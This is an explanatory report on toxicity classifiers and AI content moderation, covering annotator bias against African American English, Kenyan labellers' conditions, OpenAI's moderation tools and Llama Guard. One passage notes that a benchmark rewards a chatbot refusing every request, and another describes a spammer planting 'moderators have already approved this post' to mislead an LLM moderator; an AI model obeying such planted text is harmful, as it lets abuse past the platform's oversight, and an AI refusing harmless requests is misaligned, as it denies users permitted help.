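The archive will let the makers of a new classifier compare it with Perspective as it was in summer 2026, but not with the versions that produced most of the published results. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines. Without the models, a researcher who suspects another mistake like "I am a gay man" will be able to check it in January 2027 only if the sentence is already in the archive.

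## The people who label the examples

A classifier learns what counts as harmful from its annotators. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document Perspective's annotators. Other researchers have found that annotators' labels depend on who they are, what they believe and what they know about a text's author.

### How several opinions become one label

Developers usually find annotators through a contractor or an online marketplace for small tasks, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kumar and colleagues used Mechanical Turk for their survey of 17,280 Americans. They accepted people whose previous clients had approved at least 95% of their work, showed each participant 20 comments, and paid them $1. The median participant took 13 minutes and so earned about $4.60 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

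Annotators also need instructions, and the adjective used in them can affect what annotators look for. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues asked people how they decide whether a comment is "offensive", "toxic" or "hateful". About a fifth mentioned swearing for "offensive" and for "toxic", but only 12% did for "hateful".

One person may misread a text or click carelessly, so developers collect several ratings for each one. In another pilot, Kumar and colleagues had ten people rate each comment and checked how many ratings it took for the average to settle. The average was close to the ten-person average for 37% of comments after two ratings and for 78% after five.

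Developers then often reduce the ratings to one label by majority vote. If each annotator has a 20% chance of making a random mistake, a majority of five is wrong only when at least three of them slip:

P(3 or more of 5) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

Suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 20% of annotators belong to a community that understands certain phrases differently from everyone else. By the same formula, this community has a majority among five random annotators only 5.8% of the time, so its reading rarely becomes the label. Adding annotators, which usually reduces errors from careless work, lowers that figure further.

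In this invented example, three of the five annotators don't speak African American English and two do.

| Text | Three who don't speak it | Two who do | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw his ass yesterday" | Offensive | Harmless | Offensive |
| "You're very articulate for a Black guy" | Harmless | Offensive | Harmless |
| "Shut up, you worthless idiot" | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |

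In African American English, "his ass" can simply mean "him". The vote gives the sentence with that phrase the same label as the insult, although two of the five annotators saw nothing wrong with it. The vote also passes the backhanded compliment. A classifier trained on these labels will make both mistakes, and a test set labeled by the same kind of panel will count them as correct.

### Tweets in African American English

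*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. The researchers also ran a dialect detector, which Dodge and colleagues later used on C4, on two widely used datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets labelled by crowd-workers. The more strongly the detector associated a tweet with African American English, the more likely annotators were to have labelled it "offensive" in the first dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.36). The correlation with "hate speech" in the first dataset was slightly negative, so its annotators were not generally mistaking the dialect for hatred.

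Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English. Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second classifier flagged 26% and 4.5%, respectively.

A developer could easily have missed this, because the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94%) than for white-aligned English (88%). These figures are compatible only if at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test were already labeled "offensive", so a classifier could be accurate by flagging nearly all of them. The dataset's makers had started their search for tweets with 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, which probably brought in many reclaimed slurs. Part of the problem may therefore have arisen before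 any annotator saw a tweet.

The detector could also exaggerate the link, since it treats words such as "ass" as signs of the dialect. But the gap remained when Sap and colleagues used tweets from people who had stated their own race. The first classifier gave African American authors' tweets an average 20% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors' tweets. Calling this bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

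Two of the first dataset's makers later helped audit this kind of data. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found that, whichever set they used, the classifiers predicted abuse at higher rates for African American English.

Sap and colleagues used 1,351 tweets to test whether more information would change the labels. One group of annotators saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet received ratings from five people in each group. The table gives their answers when asked whether tweets in African American English could be offensive to anyone.

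| What annotators were told to consider | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Its author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

When annotators were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only information about race made a significant difference, reducing "yes" answers from 27% to 18%. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that a line of context can change many labels, but not which labels were right.

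### Beliefs about race and free speech

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studied what influences such ratings. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post was rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators.

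The researchers measured "racist beliefs" with questions about denying racial inequality and resenting minorities. People who scored higher on this scale tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57). So did people who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted (−0.47), although someone can think a racist remark should be legal and still call it racist.

According to the paper's summary, people with racist beliefs were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, but this result is much weaker. In the first study, beliefs correlated only with ratings of racism, at 0.09, so they accounted for less than 1% of the variation, compared with about a third for the anti-Black posts. The second study found somewhat clearer differences by politics, with conservatives rating posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist.

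Black and white annotators did not differ in how they rated African American English, contrary to what the researchers expected. So real panels split less neatly than the invented one above. The researchers suggest looking at differences of opinion among Black Americans and at the growing use of the dialect online by people who aren't Black.

### Harassment and religion

Kumar and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. All five ratings matched for only 15% of the comments. The team had deliberately picked many comments that people were likely to disagree about, so agreement would be higher for ordinary comments.

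They also estimated how each trait changes the odds that a person calls a random comment toxic, holding the other traits constant. The last column shows what each change would mean if the comparison group called 30% of comments toxic.

| Trait | Comparison group | Odds multiplied by | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 44% |
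| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

A developer could make a classifier stricter by hiring either devout or LGBTQ+ annotators, but the two groups might well object to different comments. Groups with similar average ratings can also disagree about individual comments. Kumar and colleagues found no significant overall difference between conservatives and liberals, perhaps because conservatives are more lenient about some comments and stricter about others. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, and swearing as more offensive.

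People who had been attacked were stricter, while those who had only seen abuse were more lenient. Kumar and colleagues suspect that bystanders get used to abuse. If so, annotators who read it all day may gradually change their standards.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

Kumar and colleagues spared their volunteers most of the worst material, but a company building a filter needs examples of it. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya. About three dozen of them labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that the labelling helped to build a detection tool, later included in ChatGPT, and to remove toxic text from training data.

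Perrigo's 2023 investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. Sama, the outsourcing firm that employed them, disputed several points.

| | TIME's findings | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
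| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that another former worker, Okinyi, began avoiding people after reading about rapists, and that his pregnant wife left him, saying he had changed. These accounts come from a few people and may not represent the whole team.

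Okinyi recalled reading up to 700 passages a day, or one every 46 seconds. Even 250 a day leaves just over two minutes for each, and some passages were more than 1,000 words long. If the workers' figures are right, they must have skimmed some of the text, so the pace was bad for the labels as well as for the workers.

OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

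Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work, and others lost their jobs. One labeller told Perrigo that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

In July 2023, former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). OpenAI acknowledged that the work was "challenging" (ITWeb Africa, *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*). Conditions at Sama also led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union that year (Mathenge, *Data Workers Organizing*).

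Sama gave up content moderation in 2023 but still faced lawsuits from people who had moderated Facebook for it. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was closing down and selling its assets. It blamed the lawsuits in a letter to creditors that Perrigo saw and described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

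### What to do when annotators disagree

The cheapest remedy is to keep all the annotators' labels, which developers have already paid for. A classifier could then predict that 60% of people would object to a text, or that one group would object and another wouldn't. Sap and colleagues recommend work in this direction. But a filter has to either block the text or let it through, so someone must decide how much each group's objection counts. Developers also learn little about small groups from five labels per text. If 13% of annotators are Black, about half of random panels of five will have no Black member.

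Developers could instead recruit annotators from the group that a text attacks or that a filter tends to silence. These annotators may notice insults that others miss, as the Black annotators in the 2021 study did to a small extent. But those annotators rated African American English no differently than white annotators did, so matching people by race would not have changed those ratings. Choosing people who know the dialect might work better. Recruiting from the group also means that the people targeted by the most upsetting texts have to read more of them. Experts from outside the group are not a reliable substitute. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research in which experts and crowd-workers showed similar biases.

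A third option is to let each community, or even each person, set a standard. The case for this is strong where outsiders misread a community's jokes. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which a widely used service rated a significant number of drag queens' Twitter accounts more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

Kumar and colleagues tested a simple form of personalization by choosing the best Perspective threshold for each participant. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 68%, although they seem to have chosen and tested each threshold on the same 20 comments, which would inflate the result. Setting thresholds by demographic group helped much less, and setting them by race did not help at all.

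A personal threshold can make a filter stricter or more lenient, but it can't change which texts score higher. Someone who wants to allow "I saw his ass yesterday" and block a politely worded racist post can't do so if the first scores higher. Local standards also let a racist forum approve its own abuse. They don't solve the problem for pretraining filters, because a model is trained on the same text for everyone who uses it.

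The obvious way to fix vague labeling instructions is to make them stricter. One Sama worker had to label a story in which a character is raped but later seems to take part willingly, and asked OpenAI whether the story counted as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw records no reply. A written rule would have helped, and would also let outsiders dispute OpenAI's choice.

But detailed definitions don't guarantee fair labels. Annotators for both datasets in the 2019 study had them, and their labels still varied with dialect. Rules can also make annotators agree, but that doesn't show the rules are right, because the annotators are applying the rule writer's view instead of their own.

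### Models as annotators

The Qwen Team and Penedo and colleagues had language models label the examples. This is cheaper and spares people from reading thousands of descriptions of abuse, but makes it harder to tell whose judgement the labels represent.

Models don't seem to reproduce the community's judgements on reclaimed slurs, since Chance and Chang found no kappa above 0.30. People don't always agree much either. In the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators' kappa was 0.48 on whether a tweet could offend anyone and 0.30 on whether it offended them personally. The tasks were different, so these numbers can't be used to rank models against people. Chance and Chang's result also doesn't show whose judgements the models do reproduce.

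Comparing a system's scores with the ratings of different kinds of people can show whose ratings they match most closely. Sap and colleagues tried this with Perspective. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the researchers called the test a pilot. A developer could run the same check on a language model before using it as an annotator, but only with a dataset that keeps individual ratings.

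Having several models vote doesn't necessarily help. Voting removes random mistakes when the models make them independently, but models trained on much the same web text probably share many of their mistakes. The Qwen Team checked its models' votes using a small set of examples that a few people had labelled. Those few people may have had more influence on the finished filter than any one of the thousands of annotators in a traditional dataset.

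## OpenAI's moderation service and its successor that reads a written policy

Websites that need a replacement for Perspective can use OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service that scores text and images for 13 kinds of harm. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) announced the first version in August of that year, and Markov and colleagues describe how the company built the classifier behind it. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that has no categories of its own and judges text against a policy the user writes.

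### Severity levels

Markov and colleagues started with five categories of harm and split three of them by severity. They wrote down what was acceptable and what wasn't.

| Category | Acceptable | Unwanted | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Medical text, sex education | Erotic text, including acts that could be illegal | Sexual content about minors |
| Hate | Neutral mentions of a group, hate quoted in order to comment on it | Derogatory stereotypes, support for hateful statements | Threats and calls for violence |
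| Violence | Neutral depictions in context | Threats, support for violence | Extremely graphic violence |

Self-harm and harassment had no levels. The classifier gave eight scores, one for each of the five categories and one for each entry in the last column. A developer could therefore let a crime-writing app produce violent scenes and still block the most graphic ones.

The "acceptable" column is meant to prevent false positives. When a charity quotes a racist insult to condemn it, annotators who follow this taxonomy should label only the original insult as hate. The finer levels also reduced disagreement among annotators.

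Markov and colleagues mostly used US law to decide what counted as "acts that could be illegal", and they designed the taxonomy to fit data from a largely US context. The taxonomy counts "I will kill you" as violence, although they accept that the same words may be unobjectionable in a novel.

### Choosing what to label

Only 0.03% of randomly chosen texts from OpenAI's live traffic contained threats against a group, so annotators would have had to read about 330,000 texts to find 100 examples. The team instead used the classifier to help choose what people should read. It took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information, scored everything with the latest version of the classifier, and picked texts in three ways:

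- at random, so that some of the data still resembled ordinary traffic
- from texts with high scores, which were probably harmful
- from texts scoring close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

This method, called active learning, raised the share of threats against groups to 0.67%, so annotators could find 100 in about 15,000 texts. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained unwanted content, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

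Active learning corrects false positives better than false negatives. A harmless text that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.9 has a good chance of reaching an annotator, while a coded insult scored at 0.01 can reach one only through the random draw. Even a false positive gets corrected only if the annotator sees that the text is harmless. Annotators like those in the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who labelled many tweets in African American English offensive, would often confirm the classifier's mistake.

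### Made-up sentences

At first the team had hardly any real text about self-harm, so it used GPT-3 to write some. In one prompt, it asked for a forum post about self-harm with a young teenage narrator, some spelling errors and the word "camera". Random details like these kept the examples varied.

The team also used synthetic text to correct the classifier's tendency to treat "black women" as hateful. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with social groups to make hateful examples, and with objects such as "black blanket" to make safe ones. A classifier that relied only on "black" or only on "selfish" would mislabel some of these examples.

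Jigsaw had dealt with a similar fault by adding harmless text that mentioned the groups. OpenAI's published example of a safe subject is a blanket. Sentences about blankets can teach a classifier that "black" may be a colour, but they don't train it directly on ordinary statements about Black women.

Markov and colleagues measured performance with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It averages the share of flagged texts that are harmful as the threshold moves from strict to loose. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the share of harmful texts in the test. The table shows results on live traffic as the team added each kind of training data.

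| Training data | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 |

The made-up sentences helped the classifier detect hate, but real traffic helped far more, and without that traffic the classifier could barely detect self-harm. Most researchers and small companies have no such traffic, so they have a good reason to use a large company's filter instead of building their own.

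Training on public data also caused errors. Many of the public examples of hate were short tweets, and the classifier learned to give high hate scores to text containing "#". It also flagged the phrase "all immigrants" on its own, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The team corrected some of these errors with more synthetic text, but admits that the classifier could still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual-content scores to text containing "her".

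### Checking the labels

Harmful text is so rare that random checks would have made careless annotators look accurate. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the classifier had scored above 50%. They used the first set to find where annotators were too strict and the second to find what annotators had missed.

The team also split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used each classifier to score the other half. When a score contradicted the label, the team flagged the text. Auditors then read a sample of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts.

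These checks treat the auditors' answers as correct. When annotators and auditors disagreed, the team met to discuss the cases and made the instructions more precise. If the auditors misread a dialect, the annotators would learn to misread it too.

Markov and colleagues also warn that classifiers may harm marginalised people by "muting their opinions via unweighted majority annotations", and that this is worse when the decisions concern those people. They cite research in which a classifier trained on each annotator's separate labels did as well as or better than one trained on combined labels. But they designed their own instructions to leave annotators as little room for personal judgement as possible.

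In tests against Perspective, each tool did better on data labelled with its own definitions. On OpenAI's public test set, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 for hate and Perspective 0.69. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's classifier 0.93. OpenAI's classifier was slightly ahead on other people's data, which is a fairer test. It scored 0.65 against 0.60 on hateful tweets and 0.91 against 0.88 on posts from a white supremacist forum. These results are weak evidence of performance in other languages, since only about 5% of the training examples were not in English.

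### The service today

In September 2024 OpenAI replaced the classifier with one built on GPT-4o, which handles both text and images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new classifier did better than the old one in 98% of the 40 languages tested. The new classifier also added two categories for advice on wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift, bringing the total to 13.

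| Type of harm | Categories | Does it check images? |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | General, threatening | No |
| Hate | General, threatening | No |
| Illicit advice | General, violent | No |
| Self-harm | General, stated intent, instructions | Yes |
| Sexual content | General, involving minors | General only |
| Violence | General, graphic | Yes |

OpenAI's hate category covers abuse based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste. Age and social class are not on the list. Abuse of an unprotected group, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment.

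The current one-sentence definitions omit most of the exceptions from 2022. Sex education still doesn't count as sexual content, but violence includes any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". Taken literally, that covers a history lesson about the Somme. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The company tells developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag because it mentions the harmful request.

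The service does not check audio, and it has no category for spam, false claims or leaks of personal data. If a developer sends only an image, it returns a score of 0 for every category that works only on text. A racist cartoon would therefore score 0 for hate, and a developer who hadn't read the documentation could easily think the cartoon was safe. OpenAI also tells developers not to send it suspected images of child sexual abuse. In November, OpenAI (2026) published details of a separate classifier for those images. Only approved organisations can use it.

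Grammarly uses the service to check its writing assistant, and ElevenLabs uses it alongside its own tools to check what people make with its audio products. Developers can also request moderation scores along with a reply from one of OpenAI's language models. But if the reply appears on screen as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, when the user may already have read it.

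Most developers access the classifier under the name "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model and that developers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them. As with Perspective's retraining, an upgrade could change which messages a website blocks even if no one there changes a setting.

Developers can avoid this by requesting a dated version, which Perspective never offered. OpenAI lists only one, from September 2024, so "latest" has apparently meant the same model for two years. But OpenAI decides how long that version stays available. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools, because a company can change or close the ones it provides. Researchers who move from Perspective to another company's free service still face that risk.

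OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives AUPRC scores for each category, from 0.95 for sexual content to 0.64 for threatening harassment. It acknowledges that the model may be biased against some groups but gives no error rates by group. It repeats an earlier model's improvement from 0.417 to 0.551 as evidence of progress.

### Supplying the policy as a prompt

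OpenAI had already tried having GPT-4 read a written policy. Its *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) says that this cut the time needed to change the rules from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) offers this method to anyone. Suppose the owner of a video game forum wants to ban advice on cheating. Training an ordinary classifier would require thousands of labelled posts. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the owner can write "Flag posts that explain how to cheat. Don't flag posts that report cheaters" and send this with each post. The model writes its reasoning and then a label. If the owner later decides to allow advice on cheating in single-player games, they can change the policy immediately by adding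 a sentence.

The user supplies the policy, but human experts' judgements still shape how the model interprets it. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its conclusions about how policies applied matched the experts' labels.

The model comes in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone can download either one, change it and run it on their own machines. A researcher who saves a copy can therefore repeat an experiment years later, unlike Perspective's users. OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST, a non-profit that makes open safety tools, and names SafetyKit, Tomoro and the chat platform Discord as early testers. ROOST's statement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, calls the model a "permanent shared resource".

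In their user guide, OpenAI and ROOST recommend a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggest that 400 to 600, about a page of English, works best. They advise against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggest sending ambiguous cases to a person. Adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

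### How well it follows the rules

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports OpenAI's tests of the two models. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about every policy. It also tested them on the public test set from 2022 and on ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot.

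| Model | Right on every policy | 2022 test set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The scores in the first column can be low even if a model applies each policy accurately. If a model applied each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. The smaller model does almost as well as the larger one, which matters to a forum that has to pay for the computing.

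OpenAI did not include its moderation endpoint in these comparisons, but it says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks.

Rules with exceptions are harder for models to apply. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each for 1,000 conversations, and asked models to list exactly which rules a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the list right 54.0% of the time when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3% when some rules waived or tightened others, and to 12.9% when the team rewrote the policies using invented concepts. They also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, which did no better than GPT-5.5. A moderator may only need to know whether a post breaks any rule, which is an easier task, but the drop from 54% to 35% suggests that adding exceptions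 to settle hard cases can make models less accurate.

The model is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find relevant text and sends only that text to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. A platform that copies this arrangement still depends on an ordinary classifier, because any post the classifier misses never reaches the model that reads the policy.

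The model's written reasoning can also mislead moderators. OpenAI warns that it may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so it may not explain the decision. OpenAI tested the models in different languages only with exam questions, on which the larger model's best scores were 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. These scores don't measure how well the model applies a policy in either language.

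Unlike a word list, a language model can also mistake the text it is judging for instructions. In one chat test, a user tried to make the model write "access granted" against the operator's orders. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model OpenAI made it from. A spammer might similarly add "moderators have already approved this post". OpenAI did not test this trick on moderation tasks, so it is unclear how often it would work.

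### Who writes the rules

OpenAI's moderation endpoint applies the same categories to everyone. Developers can change the thresholds, but they can't redefine hate or add a category for cheating at games. A written policy lets each community set its own standard, so a forum for drag performers and a children's homework app can treat the same insults differently. If the forum publishes its policy and removes a member's post, the member can check the post against the rules and dispute the decision, which would be much harder with only a harassment score of 0.83.

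However, the platform's owner usually writes the policy, rather than the people whose posts it removes. The owner can keep the policy secret, and a racist forum can still write one that allows its members' abuse. OpenAI's taxonomy at least gives everyone who uses it the same public definitions.

OpenAI says in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams often struggle to turn general aims into precise rules, which can leave gaps or make filters too broad. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a newer version of gpt-oss-safeguard, but in March 2026 it published ready-made policies for the model on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, with advice from two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. Small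 companies without their own experts will probably use them unchanged, in which case many products will again share OpenAI's judgement of what to prohibit.

Even careful rules leave decisions to the model. The sample policy in OpenAI's guide defines spam partly as "low-value promotional content", and unless the policy explains what makes a promotion low-value, the model has to decide. Chance and Chang argue that no written policy can anticipate every case, and found that adding definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions.

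A written policy helps most when people agree on what a post means but not on whether to allow it, as with cheating in single-player games. It helps less when the model misreads the post. A forum owner can write "Don't treat African American English as offensive", but the model can apply that rule to "I saw his ass yesterday" only if it recognises the dialect. The owner could add that post to the policy as an example. To cover every other phrase the model misreads, the owner would have to find them first, and a policy that works best at about a page has room for only a few.

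## Llama Guard and the shared lists of hazards

Users of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard supply their own rules. Meta's Llama Guard, released almost two years earlier, also reads its rules from the prompt, but Meta provides a taxonomy of hazards and trained the model on it. Most of that taxonomy now comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that began by measuring how fast computers run AI models.

### How Llama Guard works

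In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe the first version, which they built from the smallest Llama 2 language model. The prompt contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The probability it gives to "unsafe" as its first word serves as a score, so an operator can set a threshold.

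In one example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question safe and the reply unsafe, under "criminal planning". Inan and colleagues say that older tools, such as Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, don't treat assessing users' messages and assessing chatbots' replies as separate tasks.

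The team took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write replies, some that helped and some that refused. Meta's in-house red team, which usually tries to make models misbehave, then labelled 13,997 prompts and replies. Only 89 of the prompts were about self-harm.

The team also wanted the model to follow whatever list of categories it received. A legal cannabis shop, for example, might delete the category for controlled substances. So in some training examples, the team removed the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe".

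### From six categories to fourteen

Inan and colleagues called their six categories a sample taxonomy and said that no standard existed. Later versions adopted one.

| Version | Year | Categories | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 6 | Meta |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | 11 | MLCommons |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 14 | MLCommons (13), Meta (1) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 14 | MLCommons (13), Meta (1) |

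Meta left elections and defamation, two of MLCommons' 13 categories, out of Llama Guard 2 because judging them requires up-to-date facts. It added both to Llama Guard 3, along with its own category for attempts to misuse tools that run code. Llama Guard 4, which appears to be the current version, keeps the same list and also checks images.

Thirteen of Llama Guard 3's 14 hazard categories come from MLCommons and one comes from Meta, as Meta's official description of the model, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, states. Mozilla.ai's documentation page, *Llama Guard*, instead credits all 14 to MLCommons. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) write in *To Lie or Not to Lie* that Meta added the defamation category to combat misinformation. Meta did add defamation to the filter, but the category was already on MLCommons' list.

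Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine of Meta helped write both the first Llama Guard paper and MLCommons' first list, so Meta contributed to the standard that it later adopted.

### Who chose the hazards

MLCommons founded its AI safety working group in late 2023, and more than 100 people typically attended its weekly meetings. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) published the group's first list of hazards in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. Its authors included staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Intel, and academics from universities such as Stanford and Oxford.

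A few of the group's members did most of the work on the taxonomy over ten weeks. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 outside civil society experts. Most of the outside organisations they thank are British, including the media regulator Ofcom and the Antisemitism Policy Trust.

A hazard had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- Countries around the world widely recognise the activity as illegal.
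- It poses a heightened risk to society, as false information about elections does.
- It poses a heightened risk to individuals, as leaks of private information do.

Child sexual abuse meets the first condition. Demeaning a religious group is legal in some countries, including the United States, so "hate" presumably meets one of the other two.

Vidgen and colleagues described the first list and its test as preliminary. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the team found problems that could have given people a false sense of safety. The full version that followed, AILuminate, lists 12 hazards because MLCommons had moved elections into a category for specialised advice. Llama Guard 4 still uses the older list of 13.

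Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) say in *AILuminate* that anyone could join the working group, but that most members were researchers and engineers. The group chose hazards by consensus. It held no public comment period, and it wrote the standard in American English, following US cultural norms.

AILuminate's list omits bias, so a chatbot that always suggests nursing to women and engineering to men wouldn't break its rules. A separate group has begun studying bias using pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender, but it uses only stereotypes from English-speaking American settings.

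The list also omits inaccurate medical advice. Annotators check whether a reply that gives medical advice includes a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true, so a reply with the wrong dose of a medicine can pass if it includes advice to consult a doctor. Llama Guard's published definition covers any reply containing specialised medical advice, with or without a disclaimer, so a literal reading would also block a reply with the correct dose.

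AILuminate tests chatbots with 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and grades them by the share of replies that break the rules. The top grade requires a share of at most 0.1%, so a chatbot that refused every request would earn it. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that wrongly refusing harmless requests can restrict free expression, but said they lacked the resources to test for such refusals.

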